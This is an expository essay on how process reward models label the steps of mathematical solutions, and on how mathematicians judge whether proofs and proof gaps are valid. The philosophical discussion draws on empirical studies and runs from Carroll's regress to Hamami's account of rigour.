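Rollout scores also need to be combined differently, because each one is already an estimate for the whole solution. In Qwen's tests, using the last step's score worked better than taking the product or minimum of all the scores for PRMs trained on rollouts, and the reverse held for PRMs trained on human or judge labels.

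### A different completer gives a different label

The same step can get a different label when a different completer is used. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran four completers on ProcessBench solutions and found that the first error could be placed too early or too late. On problems that a completer could rarely solve, it tended to place the error too early, because it failed even from sound steps. On problems that a stronger Qwen completer easily solved, it often placed the error too late, because it corrected the mistake and still reached the right answer.

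One of Ding and colleagues' corrections divides the soft label by the completer's success rate on the whole problem, capping the result at 1. This helps valid steps that score low only because the completer is weak. It doesn't help with either step in the polygon example. If the completer solves the problem from scratch five times in eight, the false step's label rises from 0.625 to 1, and the valid step's label stays at 0. Their full method, which also softens the labels just before the apparent error, still raised a PRM's ProcessBench score from 19.9 to 59.1.

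*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels from seven Qwen models with the human labels in PRM800K's test set. Accuracy ranged from 61.0% to 66.5%, well below the 86% in Math-Shepherd's small check on easier problems. Larger models weren't reliably more accurate. A general model with 32 billion parameters reached 63.1%, compared with 65.5% for a mathematical model with 1.5 billion.

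To catch false steps that pass, Xie and colleagues had a language model read the successful rollouts and discount any that explicitly corrected the step. With the stronger of two judge models, this raised the accuracy of one completer's labels from 61.0% to 71.0%. The check can't fix the label of a valid step from which every rollout fails, so during training they also revised labels that strongly conflicted with the PRM's predictions.

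The researchers chose two examples to illustrate both kinds of error. In the first, the task is to add the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. The solution treats 481 as prime, although 481 = 13 × 37, and a PRM trained on plain rollout labels gave that step 88.9 out of 100. In the second, the same PRM gave only 40.3 to a step that correctly converts 212 in base 3 to 23. The PRM trained with both corrections gave the first step 35.8 and the second 89.1.

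Xie and colleagues argue that correctness belongs to the reasoning itself and shouldn't depend on the policy. That seems right if a correct step is one that is true or follows from earlier steps. It is less clear if a correct step must also help solve the problem, because a route that is hopeless for one solver can be easy for another.

### The case for rewarding progress

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) reject the assumption that a step's reward should measure its correctness. They argue that if the aim is to find right answers, the reward should serve that aim, and a model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way. But they think the ordinary rollout label is the wrong measure, because it mixes the merit of a step with the merit of everything before it.

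Suppose one step lowers the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.55, and another raises it from 0.20 to 0.40. The rollout label favours the first, even though it did harm. Setlur and colleagues would reward the change instead. If q_μ(i) is the chance that a model μ reaches the right answer after the first i steps, the progress made by step i is

$$A_\mu(i) = q_\mu(i) - q_\mu(i-1)$$

They call μ the prover, although its job is only to finish solutions. The full reward combines the policy's own chance of success with the prover's progress:

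$$q_\pi(i) + \alpha A_\mu(i)$$

Here π is the policy and α sets the weight on progress.

The prover has to differ from the policy. If they are the same, adding the progress term gives the same training update as rewarding outcomes alone, because the standard algorithm already compares each step with what the policy would otherwise achieve. Progress is close to zero when the prover is so weak that it fails from every step, or so strong that it succeeds from every step.

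The policy itself can serve as a prover of medium strength if it tries K times and only the best attempt is kept. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, the best of K succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. When a step raises q from 0.1 to 0.3, the progress is 0.20 with K = 1 and 0.42 with K = 4, but only 0.03 with K = 32, because 32 attempts would nearly always have succeeded without the step. In Setlur and colleagues' search experiments, K = 4 worked best.

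The tests used Google's Gemma models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Search guided by the combined reward was over 8% more accurate than choosing among complete solutions with an outcome reward model, and used computing power 1.5 to 5 times as efficiently. In reinforcement learning, accuracy was over 6% higher than with outcome rewards, and training needed only a sixth to a fifth as many samples. The prover doesn't have to be better than the policy. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for training both itself and the 9-billion-parameter model.

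These results, like those of Lightman and colleagues, count only right final answers, so they don't show that the steps are sound. In the polygon example, suppose the prover solves the problem from scratch six times out of eight. The false step's progress is then −0.125, which is better than a hard label of 1. But the valid step's progress is −0.75, so it still ranks far below the false one.

### Joining the step to the outcome

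Conditional reward modelling tries to make the step scores add up to a prediction about the final answer. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, define a wrong state as one from which the solution can no longer reach the correct answer. Their model estimates h(t), the probability that step t enters a wrong state given that no earlier step did. The chance of getting through all T steps is then

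$$S(T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \bigl(1 - h(t)\bigr)$$

The reward for step t is log(1 − h(t)), so the rewards for a whole solution sum to log S(T). For example, if three steps have h = 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, S(3) is 0.405, and the third step accounts for most of the penalty.

The method reached 43.3% on the 2024 AIME when the policy trained without any check on its final answers, compared with 10.0% for an ordinary PRM and 30.0% for training that did check answers. Locating the wrong step also improved best-of-128 selection on competition problems, where accuracy was 56.6% when the reward model learned from the full step labels and 38.2% when it learned only from whether each answer was right.

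But the definition of a wrong state depends entirely on the outcome. A false step doesn't count as a wrong state if the solution can still reach the right answer, and the training treats every solution with a right answer as free of wrong states. The solution about Tyrion's face masks would therefore pass, even with the false step "2 days in a day". The step labels come from Math-Shepherd, so a valid step can also count as a wrong state if the completer never reaches the right answer from it.

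*DuaShepherd* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead separates correctness from potential. Its model gives each step one score for whether the reasoning so far is correct and another for the chance of reaching the right answer, then multiplies the two. On ProcessBench, a PRM trained on PRM800K scored 57.5, one trained on Math-Shepherd's labels scored 25.3, and the combined model scored 65.5. Potential evidently helps even with finding errors. But the correctness score still depends on human judgment, because Wu and colleagues produced its training labels with a model trained on PRM800K's human annotations.

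## Do mathematicians agree on whether a step is valid?

Mathematicians nearly always agree in rejecting a short proof that contains a clear mistake. They agree much less about steps that are true but given without a reason.

Two mathematicians can give a step different verdicts for several reasons. In step 4 of the √2 proof, "p squared is even, so p is even", one of them might doubt that the inference holds. Or both might accept the inference but disagree about whether the author needed to justify it. They might also have different tasks in mind. Someone reading a research paper can take the step for granted, while someone marking an exercise may think the point was to prove this kind of fact. A verdict of "valid" or "invalid" doesn't show which reason applies, so the most useful studies are those in which mathematicians explained their verdicts.

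### Six short proofs

In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock asked 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates at Loughborough University to judge six short arguments, one at a time, as valid or invalid. The first four were students' attempts to prove that if n² is divisible by 3, then so is n. Step 4 of the √2 proof relies on the same claim, with 2 in place of 3.

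| Argument | Content | Mathematicians who accepted it (of 12) | Students who accepted it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra in which n stands for two different numbers | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | Proof by contradiction, with a case for each possible remainder | 7 | 11 |
| 3 | Writes n · n = 3x and concludes at once that 3 divides n | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | Assumes from the start that n is a multiple of 3 | 0 | 11 |
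| 5 | A calculus argument for the integral of 1/x | 6 | 11 |
| 6 | A proof about prime numbers that uses a false general claim | 0 | 8 |

All 12 mathematicians rejected the three arguments with clear mistakes. Argument 6, for example, relies on the claim that any number leaving remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that does the same. The number 9 is a counterexample, since its only prime factor is 3. The mathematicians split on the other three arguments.

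Argument 3 has the same gap as step 4. The inference holds because 3 is prime, and a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors, but the student doesn't mention this. Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, had already given the same argument to eight mathematicians and recorded them thinking aloud. All eight noticed the fact about primes that would fill the gap, but they struggled to reach a verdict because they didn't know which theorems the student's class had covered. One remarked that it would be silly to set the problem to students who already knew the fact about primes. Five eventually judged the argument invalid, all with some reservation. Weber attributes their difficulty to the task being underspecified, which seems right, since they could see why the inference holds but were unsure what the student had been asked to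 show.

Five of the 12 Loughborough mathematicians rejected Argument 2, which is harder to explain because the researchers who first used these student proofs had presented it as the genuine one. One complained that the student had most of the ingredients but put them in the wrong order and didn't explain them. Only one of Weber's eight rejected it, objecting to the awkward first three lines. A strict reader could also object that it takes 3k to be positive and so skips n = 1 and n = 2, although the same algebra covers them. But 12 is a small sample, and even if it had been a random sample of mathematicians, which it wasn't, five rejections would fit a true rejection rate anywhere from about 15% to 72%.

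### A disputed calculus argument

Argument 5 starts from the usual rule for integrating a power of x:

$$\int x^k\,dx = \frac{x^{k+1}}{k+1} + c \qquad (k \neq -1)$$

The rule breaks down at k = −1, where it would divide by zero. To get round this, the argument adjusts the constant of integration and looks at what happens as k approaches −1:

1. Let y = (x^(k+1) − 1)/(k + 1), which differs from the formula above only by a constant.
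2. Let n = 1/(k + 1). Rearranging step 1 gives x = (1 + y/n)^n.
3. As k approaches −1 from above, n grows without limit, and (1 + y/n)^n approaches e^y "by properties of e".
4. So y approaches ln x, and the integral of 1/x is ln x + c.

The conclusion is correct. With x = 2 and k = −0.99, y is 0.6956, close to ln 2 = 0.6931. Yet six mathematicians accepted the argument and six rejected it. One asked how the author was defining e and the logarithm, since mathematicians usually define the logarithm as this integral. She added, "I bet it works". Another thought the argument was probably valid but worried about how many assumptions it left unstated.

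Two of the proof's steps do need more support than they get. The fact about e in step 3 is standard when y is fixed, but here y changes as n grows. Step 4 assumes that the limit of the integrals is the integral of the limit, which is not always true. A spike of height n and width 1/n, just to the right of zero, is a counterexample. As n grows, the height at any given point eventually drops to 0, but the area under the spike is always 1. Both steps can be justified here for positive x, but a reader has to know why.

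Inglis and Alcock suggested two explanations for such splits. Some mathematicians may have missed a problem that others saw, in which case pointing it out should resolve the disagreement. Or the mathematicians may have seen the same things and applied different standards.

A larger study supports the second explanation. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 research-active mathematicians to judge one purported proof from undergraduate calculus. They disagreed substantially about whether it was valid. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it, and people who rejected it were more confident than people who accepted it. The researchers then showed those who had accepted the proof a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it, and most did not change their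 verdict.

If they had overlooked a fatal flaw, more of them would probably have changed their answers. Some may have been reluctant to give up their first answer, but the difference between pure and applied mathematicians also suggests that standards vary. Inglis and colleagues concluded that contemporary mathematicians do not share a single standard of validity.

### Ordinary proofs and unusual ones

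Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, found much more agreement when they gave 94 mathematicians five arguments: two typical textbook proofs, one argument with only empirical evidence, one picture, and one proof that relied on a computer. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2019), in *What do mathematicians mean by proof?*, report that over 98% accepted each textbook proof and over 98% rejected the empirical argument. The computer-assisted proof was acceptable to 62% and the visual one to 39%.

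The mathematicians regarded the last two as atypical and knew that many colleagues might judge them differently. Even how an author presents a picture can matter. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos found in *On the persuasiveness of visual arguments in mathematics* that mathematicians were more persuaded by a visual argument when text described the image.

The two large studies are compatible because they used different arguments. Weber and Czocher's textbook proofs used standard methods of inference, which hardly anyone disputes. A calculus argument can look just as elementary but leave out something that some readers think essential. The rate of agreement therefore depends heavily on which arguments a researcher picks, and neither study measures it for mathematics as a whole. The studies also don't measure agreement on individual steps, because the mathematicians judged whole arguments.

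Argument 2 doesn't fit this explanation very well, because its methods are standard too. Some readers may have rejected it because the writing was clumsy or because they knew a student had written it.

Mathematicians seem to share a general idea of what a proof is. Davies, Alcock and Jones asked students and mathematicians what mathematicians mean by proof, and collected 175 short answers. They then had 29 mathematicians compare pairs of answers and choose the better one in each pair. The researchers repeatedly split these judges into two random groups and compared the groups' rankings. The typical correlation was 0.68, compared with 0.39 for judges who had not studied mathematics beyond the age of 16.

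Mathematicians who share this idea can still disagree about how rigorous a particular proof is. Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, asked 112 mathematicians, 47 of them PhD students, how well various adjectives described a published geometry proof. Four of the adjectives measured precision: "careful", "meticulous", "precise" and "rigorous". A statistical analysis sorted the participants into three groups. One group of 51 rated the proof high on precision, and the other two, totalling 61, rated it low. Participants were not asked whether the proof was valid, so a low rating doesn't mean they rejected it. But labellers told to pass only rigorous steps could apply that instruction quite differently from one another.

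### How mathematicians check a line

Weber's interviews are unusually helpful for thinking about step labels because he also analysed the verdicts line by line. His eight mathematicians read the four student arguments and up to four harder ones, all in number theory. Between them they made 225 judgements about individual assertions:

- They accepted 122 immediately, without comment.
- They rejected 20.
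- They could not decide about 6.
- They were unsure about 77 at first, then found a reason to accept them.

The mathematician worked out something close to a proof of the step in only 15 of those 77 cases. In 33 cases an informal explanation was enough, and in 19 the mathematician relied on examples alone. The other 10 didn't fit a category.

One of the harder proofs uses the claim that a number leaving remainder 3 when divided by 4 cannot be a perfect square. One mathematician checked this by squaring a general odd number, 2k + 1, and finding that the result always leaves remainder 1. Another squared 5, 6, 7 and 8, got remainders of 1, 0, 1 and 0, and then tried 24. Both accepted the step, so their labels would match even though only the first came close to proving it. A third mathematician accepted a different claim, about 3^a + 1 for every even number a, after checking only a = 2.

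These checks also use knowledge that isn't on the page. A mathematician may accept a step for a reason she supplied herself, and the author may have had a different reason or none. Weber's participants may have used examples more than most mathematicians would, since none of them specialised in number theory. The participant who squared the numbers 5 to 8 said he wouldn't ordinarily check proofs this way but found it appropriate in number theory.

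Mathematicians' own accounts of how they read are not always reliable. Several of Weber's participants said they first get an overview of a proof and then go back for the details, and seven of the eight did identify the proof technique before checking individual lines. Inglis and Alcock tracked their readers' eye movements and found no sign of an initial skim. On average, mathematicians had used half their reading time before they first looked at the last line. One said she usually scans a proof first, but her eye movements showed no such scan. She may still scan longer proofs, since the ones in the study had only a few lines each.

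The mathematicians moved their gaze between lines about 79 times per proof, compared with 53 for the undergraduates, and most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines. Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were searching for the unstated reasons that connect one line to the next.

To test this, the researchers counted how often a reader of argument 6 looked back at the previous line and then returned. Mathematicians did this 14.9 more times at transitions that needed a reason than at those that didn't, and undergraduates did it 5.0 more times. This supports the researchers' explanation, but less strongly than it appears to, because six of the eight transitions needed a reason, so anyone who looked back more often everywhere would also show a larger difference.

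### The author and the assignment

Mathematicians can judge the same argument differently depending on who they are told wrote it. Davies, Miller and Infante (2021), in *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, interviewed nine mathematicians at a university in the eastern United States. They removed some details from three short proofs. They first told each mathematician that a colleague had presented the shortened proofs in a lecture, then that a student had written them.

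Most of the mathematicians accepted the colleague's proofs but were more critical of the same text when it came from a student. One said that she assumed by default that a colleague's work was correct. Others thought gaps were useful in a lecture because they make students think about why a step works. But a gap in a student's proof leaves it unclear whether the student knows why. One mathematician admitted to saying "I can do that, but you can't" to her students.

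In one of the proofs, the mathematicians discussed the same inference as in step 4, from n² being even to n being even. One said the jump didn't bother her at all, because nobody would write what was on the page without understanding it. For three others, the setting changed how they judged the writing but not their view of the mathematics. They said they would forgive a gap in an exam but expect the details in homework. One of the three also said she would be happy with a shortened proof from a student in an advanced course but less convinced by the same proof from a student in an introductory one.

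The effect of authorship may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because the mathematicians always judged the colleague's version first. When they judged the student's version, they were rereading the text, and this time they also had to give it a mark out of ten.

Mathematicians still disagree when they give proofs marks instead of a simple verdict. In *Mathematics Professors’ Evaluation of Students’ Proofs* (Moore, 2016), four professors gave each of seven student proofs a mark out of ten. Their marks differed by three points or more on at least four proofs. They agreed that the most important qualities were logical correctness, clarity, fluency and evidence of understanding. But to turn these into a mark, they had to make difficult judgements about how serious each error was and what the student had been thinking.

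### What referees check

Experts check proofs most seriously when they referee research papers. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (2024), the sociologist Christian Greiffenhagen interviewed 87 journal editors and eight people who worked for publishers, and collected about 100 technical referee reports. His interviewees said that refereeing a paper takes eight to ten hours on average, though some had spent 50 hours or more. At the pace of the Hard2Verify annotators, about 16 minutes a step, a referee would check only 30 to 38 steps in the average time.

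Referees therefore usually work out the structure of a paper's argument, find the places where the real difficulty should lie, and read those closely, rather than going through the paper line by line. One said that he might open a 70-page paper at page 37 because he had thought about the problem before and knew where the crucial part had to be. Another admitted to reading the first part of a 34-page paper carefully and believing the second part because it was plausible. Referees slow down when something looks suspicious, such as a result that seems too strong for the methods used. Andersen had found much the same in interviews with seven mathematicians.

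Referees may also check a paper less closely if the author has a good record in the area, and more closely if the author has just finished a PhD or has a reputation for sloppy work. Editors defended this partly because it saves referees' time and partly because they hold the author primarily responsible for errors. They want a referee to be confident that the result is very probably right. A line in a published proof may therefore never have been checked separately.

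Referees rarely find serious mistakes. Much more often, they can't see how the author got from one line to the next, and they may not know whether the problem lies in the proof or in their own understanding. One referee wrote that a proof had a gap and added, "I don't know how serious it is". Another referee objected to a proof in the first round, then wrote in the second that he wasn't sure why he had objected, since the result now seemed straightforward.

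Most of a referee's questions about a proof have easy answers, but some expose a real error. When Andrew Wiles submitted his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the referee Nick Katz frequently emailed him questions, nearly all of which Wiles could answer easily. One looked like a request for more detail but led to a fundamental flaw in the argument, which Katz had missed when Wiles went through the proof in a lecture course.

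Greiffenhagen also found cases in which the author remained sure of a proof, the referee remained unconvinced, and neither could persuade the other. We can't tell how common such cases are, because most journals ask only one referee to check a paper's correctness and so rarely learn whether a second would agree. One editor couldn't get anyone to give even a quick opinion on a paper, and learned why only when a specialist told him at a party that people in the field doubted the result but nobody had found a mistake.

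## When is a gap in a proof acceptable?

No author can remove every gap from a proof, if a gap is any place where the text doesn't state why the next line follows. Lewis Carroll showed this in 1895 in a short dialogue, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. Achilles presents an argument based on Euclid:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
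- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but asks why he has to accept Z. Achilles persuades him to grant a further statement, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise then asks why he has to accept Z now that he has accepted A, B and C. Achilles needs a statement D to justify that step, and then another to justify the step from A, B, C and D to Z. Each statement he adds leaves one more inference to justify.

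The same thing could happen with step 4 of the √2 proof, "p squared is even, so p is even". A strict reader could ask the author to state the general fact that a whole number with an even square is even. The step then needs only the rule that "if A then B" and A together give B. If the reader asks for that rule as a further line, she is making the Tortoise's demand. At some point she has to use a rule that no line justifies. Proof assistants avoid the regress because their rules are part of the program, not lines in the proof.

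Carroll's argument shows that every standard of proof must allow some inferences without a stated reason. It leaves open how many, and it doesn't excuse any particular gap. Allowing only the basic rules of logic is possible but makes proofs enormously long. Bourbaki, a group of mathematicians who tried to rebuild mathematics from set theory, wrote that even the tiniest proof at the start of their treatise would take several hundred symbols to write in full (Hamami, *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*).

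### What the author had in mind

In 2003 the philosopher Don Fallis classified gaps by what the author had worked out before writing the line. Hamami, in *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference*, an earlier paper, builds on his definitions:

- An author leaves an *inferential* gap if the chain of statements she has in mind is not a proof. Someone who believes that p must be divisible by 4 whenever p² is has left one in the false proof that √4 is irrational.
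- She leaves an *enthymematic* gap if she doesn't write down the whole chain she has in mind. Step 4 is an example if its author thought about odd numbers and decided to spare the reader the details.
- She leaves an *untraversed* gap if she hasn't tried to check directly that each statement follows from earlier ones by a basic inference. Step 4 is an example if its author remembered the line from a textbook and never asked why it holds.
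- An untraversed gap is *universally untraversed* if nobody else has checked the inference either. A paper might say that "the other eleven cases are similar" when the author worked through one case and everyone else took her word for the rest.

Only an inferential gap necessarily involves a mistake. Fallis thought authors leave enthymematic gaps mainly to communicate efficiently, because readers can follow the new ideas more easily without steps they could supply themselves. An untraversed gap may also be harmless, but its author doesn't know whether it is.

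Step 4 can be either of two kinds of gap with the same wording, which helps explain why mathematicians forgave a gap in a colleague's proof but queried the same gap in a student's. They were guessing at what the writer had worked out. Anyone who grades a model's written steps has to make a similar guess, usually with less evidence.

Andersen (2020), in *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs*, interviewed mathematicians about their refereeing to study the gaps that authors leave on purpose, and found that refereeing limits how many gaps of certain kinds appear in published proofs. But referees mostly read closely where something looks difficult or suspicious, so a plausible step that nobody has checked still has a fair chance of being published.

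### Could someone turn it into a formal proof?

The obvious definitions of a gap in terms of formal proof fail, even though they don't depend on anyone's state of mind. For example, if a gap is any inference for which the author hasn't written out a formal derivation, then nearly every published proof is full of gaps, including those that mathematicians consider complete.

Defining a gap instead as an inference for which no formal derivation exists would count far too few gaps. The prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among large numbers, has a formal proof in Isabelle. Under this definition, an author could therefore state the axioms, write "therefore the prime number theorem", and leave no gap. Hamami rejects both definitions for these reasons.

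The usual compromise comes from the mathematician Saunders Mac Lane, who described a proof as a sketch with enough detail for a "routine translation" into a formal proof. Philosophers call this the standard view of rigour. Hamami at first thought it too vague to assess, because people who formalise proofs almost never find the work routine. In his later paper, he defined "routine" exactly and defended the view.

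He starts with how a reader judges a proof. If she can't see at once that an inference I holds, she breaks it into smaller inferences that she can see. A proof is rigorous in her community if, for every I, a typical member can find a decomposition D and checks V₁, …, Vₙ such that

$$D(I) = \langle I_1, \dots, I_n \rangle \quad \text{and} \quad V_i(I_i) = \text{valid for every } i$$

Decomposing an inference means searching for a small proof of it. The decomposition counts only if the search method is common knowledge in the community and can find the proof in a reasonable time. An inference that would take a typical mathematician a few days to prove is therefore an unacceptable gap, even if it is correct.

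Each check V compares a small inference with a rule that the reader already has. In Hamami's model, she begins her training with some axioms and basic logic. Whenever she derives a conclusion from some premises, she may keep the pattern as a new rule. Once she has proved the fact behind step 4, for instance, she can add

$$X^2 \text{ is even} \;\Rightarrow\; X \text{ is even}$$

and accept the step at a glance from then on.

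The translation into a formal proof reverses this process. It first inserts the small inferences that the reader found. It then replaces each learned rule with the derivation she learned it from, and repeats this until only her original axioms and basic logic are left. This has to end, because each rule came from earlier ones and her training had a beginning. Finally, it rewrites the result in a formal system. The translation is "routine" in the sense that it is mechanical, but it can still be far too long for a person to carry out. Hamami concludes that if a mathematician judges a proof rigorous in the way the model describes, the translation will succeed.

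The conclusion depends heavily on the idealised training. A reader in the model can't have a rule she didn't derive, but real students also pick up rules from teachers and from repeated success. A student who has seen proofs for √2, √3 and √5 might pick up the rule "if n divides p², then n divides p", which holds for 2, 3 and 5 but not for 4. The translation would then have no derivation to replace her rule with.

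Hamami accepts that his account of how mathematicians judge proofs is an empirical claim and needs more support. Weber's interviews give mixed evidence. The mathematicians he interviewed accepted about half of the assertions immediately, which at least fits the idea of learned rules. But when they hesitated before accepting one, they seldom worked out anything close to a proof. They may still have been able to find the small proofs, which is all that Hamami's definition requires.

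### Objections to the standard view

Michael Detlefsen objects that mathematicians can present a proof so that its rigour is clear without making a formal version either apparent or routine, which he takes to suggest that rigour and formalisation are separate concerns. Hamami replies that readers don't need to think about formal proofs. They apply the rules they have learned, and it follows that the proof can be formalised. This answers the objection, but it also means that formal proof doesn't help explain how readers spot gaps.

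Brendan Larvor points out that ordinary inferences depend on their subject matter, while formal ones depend only on their form. For example, Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes uses the fact that a number greater than 1 can't divide both n and n + 1. Hamami treats this as another learned rule, one that applies only to whole numbers.

Larvor also argues that formalising a proof changes it so much that it is no longer the same reasoning. Hamami replies by comparing the translation to compiling a computer program, where nobody expects the machine code to read like the original. The comparison seems fair if we only want to know whether the conclusion follows, but it is less satisfying if we also want a reader to see why, which the compiled version is likely to obscure.

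Another of Larvor's objections resembles Carroll's regress. If a proof of a theorem C is only a recipe for a formal proof, then it supports a different claim, C′, that a suitable formal proof exists. But C′ is also a mathematical claim, so it needs a proof, which would be another recipe. Hamami's account avoids the regress because the reader first judges the proof of C by ordinary means and only then has grounds to believe C′.

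Fenner Tanswell worries that one informal proof can correspond to many formal ones. A formal version of step 4 could rule out odd numbers, or it could use the fact that a prime dividing a product must divide one of its factors. If the informal proof owes its rigour to a formal one, we need to know which one, and why the same text couldn't also correspond to an incorrect formal proof. For Hamami, the relevant formal proofs are those that the routine translation produces. He doesn't need there to be only one, and they will be correct if the reader judged the informal proof correctly.

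Yehuda Rav doubted that a proof's formal version captures what matters in the proof. He also suggested that filling in intermediate steps might never end. Tatton-Brown (2020), in *Rigour and proof*, responds to that worry with an account of how students learn to write and read proofs. Early in a course, they see proofs with almost every logical step on the page, such as one showing from the axioms that the square of a non-zero real number is positive. Tatton-Brown argues that proofs meeting the standard they learn can be formalised as a result, even if the students never think about formal systems.

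He largely agrees with John Burgess that an author has to give enough steps to convince readers that the proof could, in principle, be broken down fully into obvious steps. But he doesn't think an account like Hamami's can succeed, because mathematicians don't work from a list of rules that anyone could specify in advance, and new proofs often contain new kinds of inference. A strict grader would be most likely to misjudge those new inferences, since an unfamiliar step can look unjustified.

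### Gaps relative to a community

Before he defended the standard view, Hamami proposed a definition that doesn't mention formal proofs. It relies on the logician Dag Prawitz's idea that an inference is an operation that takes grounds for the premises and produces a ground for the conclusion. In mathematical induction, the premises are that a statement holds for 0 and that if it holds for any number, it also holds for the next. The operation starts from the ground for 0 and applies the second premise n times to produce a ground for the statement about n.

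An inference is valid in a community if its operation produces what that community counts as a ground, and a gap is a failure to carry out a valid inference. Fallis's categories fit this account well. In an inferential gap, the writer misjudges the result of the operation. In an enthymematic gap, the writer doesn't communicate all the operations, and in an untraversed gap, the writer hasn't performed them.

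The main advantage of this account is that it can handle changing standards. Euclid's first proposition constructs an equilateral triangle by drawing two circles and taking a point where they cross. For about two thousand years, readers generally accepted the diagram as showing that the circles cross, but modern mathematicians want a proof. Hamami calls this a rigorisation gap, because the inference met the standards of its time but not those of a later time.

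A calculation by Jacob Bernoulli, which Tatton-Brown discusses, has a gap of the same sort:

$$1 = \left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \cdots\right) - \left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac14 + \cdots\right) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac16 + \tfrac1{12} + \cdots$$

The second equality comes from subtracting the two series term by term. The result is right, but both series in brackets have infinite sums, as Bernoulli knew, so the subtraction makes no sense by today's standards. Stopping after n terms fixes this. The sum is then 1 − 1/(n + 1), which approaches 1 as n grows.

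Mathematicians of the period treated infinite series this freely even though doing so sometimes led to false or contradictory results. This is a problem for a standard that depends on the community. If the community accepted the method, the inference was valid by that standard, and we can say only that later mathematicians disagreed. The standard view makes it easier to say that the method was unreliable all along.

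### Proofs that convince and proofs that need repair

Kenny Easwaran's 2009 condition is that a proof should be transferable. De Toffoli (2020) explains in *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics* that a transferable proof is one that can convince a relevant expert who just considers its statements, without knowing how the author came up with them.

Easwaran wanted to distinguish ordinary proofs from probabilistic ones. To test whether a very large number is prime, a computer can choose smaller numbers at random and run a check with each. In a standard version of the test, a number that isn't prime passes each check with probability at most 1/4, so it passes 20 of them with probability below one in a trillion. Few long proofs are that reliable. But a reader can't tell from the output whether the 20 numbers were chosen at random or the author picked them because they gave the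 desired result, so she has to trust the author.

Under transferability, the gap in step 4 is acceptable because an expert can fill it from what they already know. A gap is unacceptable if readers can fill it only by trusting the author. For example, an author can report having checked the remaining cases, without showing the work, only if an expert could check them too.

Mathematicians also accept some proofs that are wrong as they stand. In 1887, Camille Jordan published a proof that a closed curve which doesn't cross itself divides the plane into an inside and an outside. Oswald Veblen claimed in 1905 that it was flawed, but Thomas Hales has since argued that it was basically valid, if a little unpolished. Grigori Perelman's papers proving the Poincaré conjecture contained some incorrect statements and incomplete arguments. Mathematicians who worked through the details found no problems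 that his own methods couldn't fix, and they credit him with the proof.

Joshua Habgood-Coote and Fenner Tanswell call a proof fixable if other experts can correct its mistakes without developing significant new mathematics. Fixability is hard to reconcile with transferability, because if a reader has to discover an error and think of a way round it, the text and her background knowledge weren't enough to convince her. Perelman's case suggests that transferability, read strictly, is too strong a requirement.

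But a gap isn't acceptable just because someone can fix it. Any mathematician could fix a nonsensical proof that √2 is irrational by replacing it with the usual one. Perelman deserved credit for proving the Poincaré conjecture because his plan worked and the repairs didn't change it. So it seems better to require that the plan is sound and that the community can correct any errors. This standard applies to whole proofs, and most labelling guides for process supervision would still have annotators mark a faulty line as wrong, however easy it was to repair.

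### Justified by an argument with a hole in it

In 1910 Max Dehn published an argument for a lemma about surfaces in three-dimensional spaces, and other mathematicians used the lemma to prove further results. Hellmuth Kneser found a serious gap in the argument in 1929, and Christos Papakyriakopoulos finally proved the lemma in 1957. De Toffoli thinks it is too strict to say that only a genuine proof can justify a mathematical belief, because Dehn's belief would then have been unjustified from the start, even though he had done what a careful mathematician should do.

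De Toffoli proposes that mathematicians are justified in believing a theorem if they have a *simil-proof*. This is an argument that broadly meets the mathematical community's standards and that somebody has accepted after checking all its parts. It must also be shareable, meaning that people with the right training could grasp it, and see why it is supposed to be correct, from a presentation that may leave things out. A simil-proof can be wrong, and it can lose its status. Gauss's first proof of the fundamental theorem of algebra counted as one in 1799 but wouldn't today, because modern readers see the gaps in it.

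A mathematician *has* a simil-proof only if she is willing to share it, able to reply to challenges, and prepared to abandon a step she can't defend. De Toffoli contrasts her with Gianna, an imaginary mathematician who recognises theorems extremely reliably but can't give arguments for them. Gianna may be right more often than her colleagues, but when she is wrong, nobody can find the mistake. One could make the same complaint about a model that produces right answers without reasoning anyone can check.

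This suggests that asking the author about a gap is a practical way to tell whether it is enthymematic or untraversed. Hamami describes a stricter test, a game in which a challenger questions the premises and inferences of a proof and a defender answers. The defender can use only what she had worked out before she claimed the proof was rigorous. Suppose an author never thought about why step 4 holds but can work out the reason as soon as someone asks. She would lose Hamami's game but would probably satisfy De Toffoli, who requires only a suitable reply.

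### The abc conjecture

Everyone eventually agreed that Dehn's proof had a gap, but mathematicians did not reach such agreement about Shinichi Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture.

The conjecture is about whole numbers a, b and c with no common factor such that a + b = c. Let r be the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. Usually c is smaller than r, but there are exceptions. In 3 + 125 = 128, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so r is only 30. The conjecture is that for any exponent greater than 1, c is larger than r raised to that exponent in only finitely many cases.

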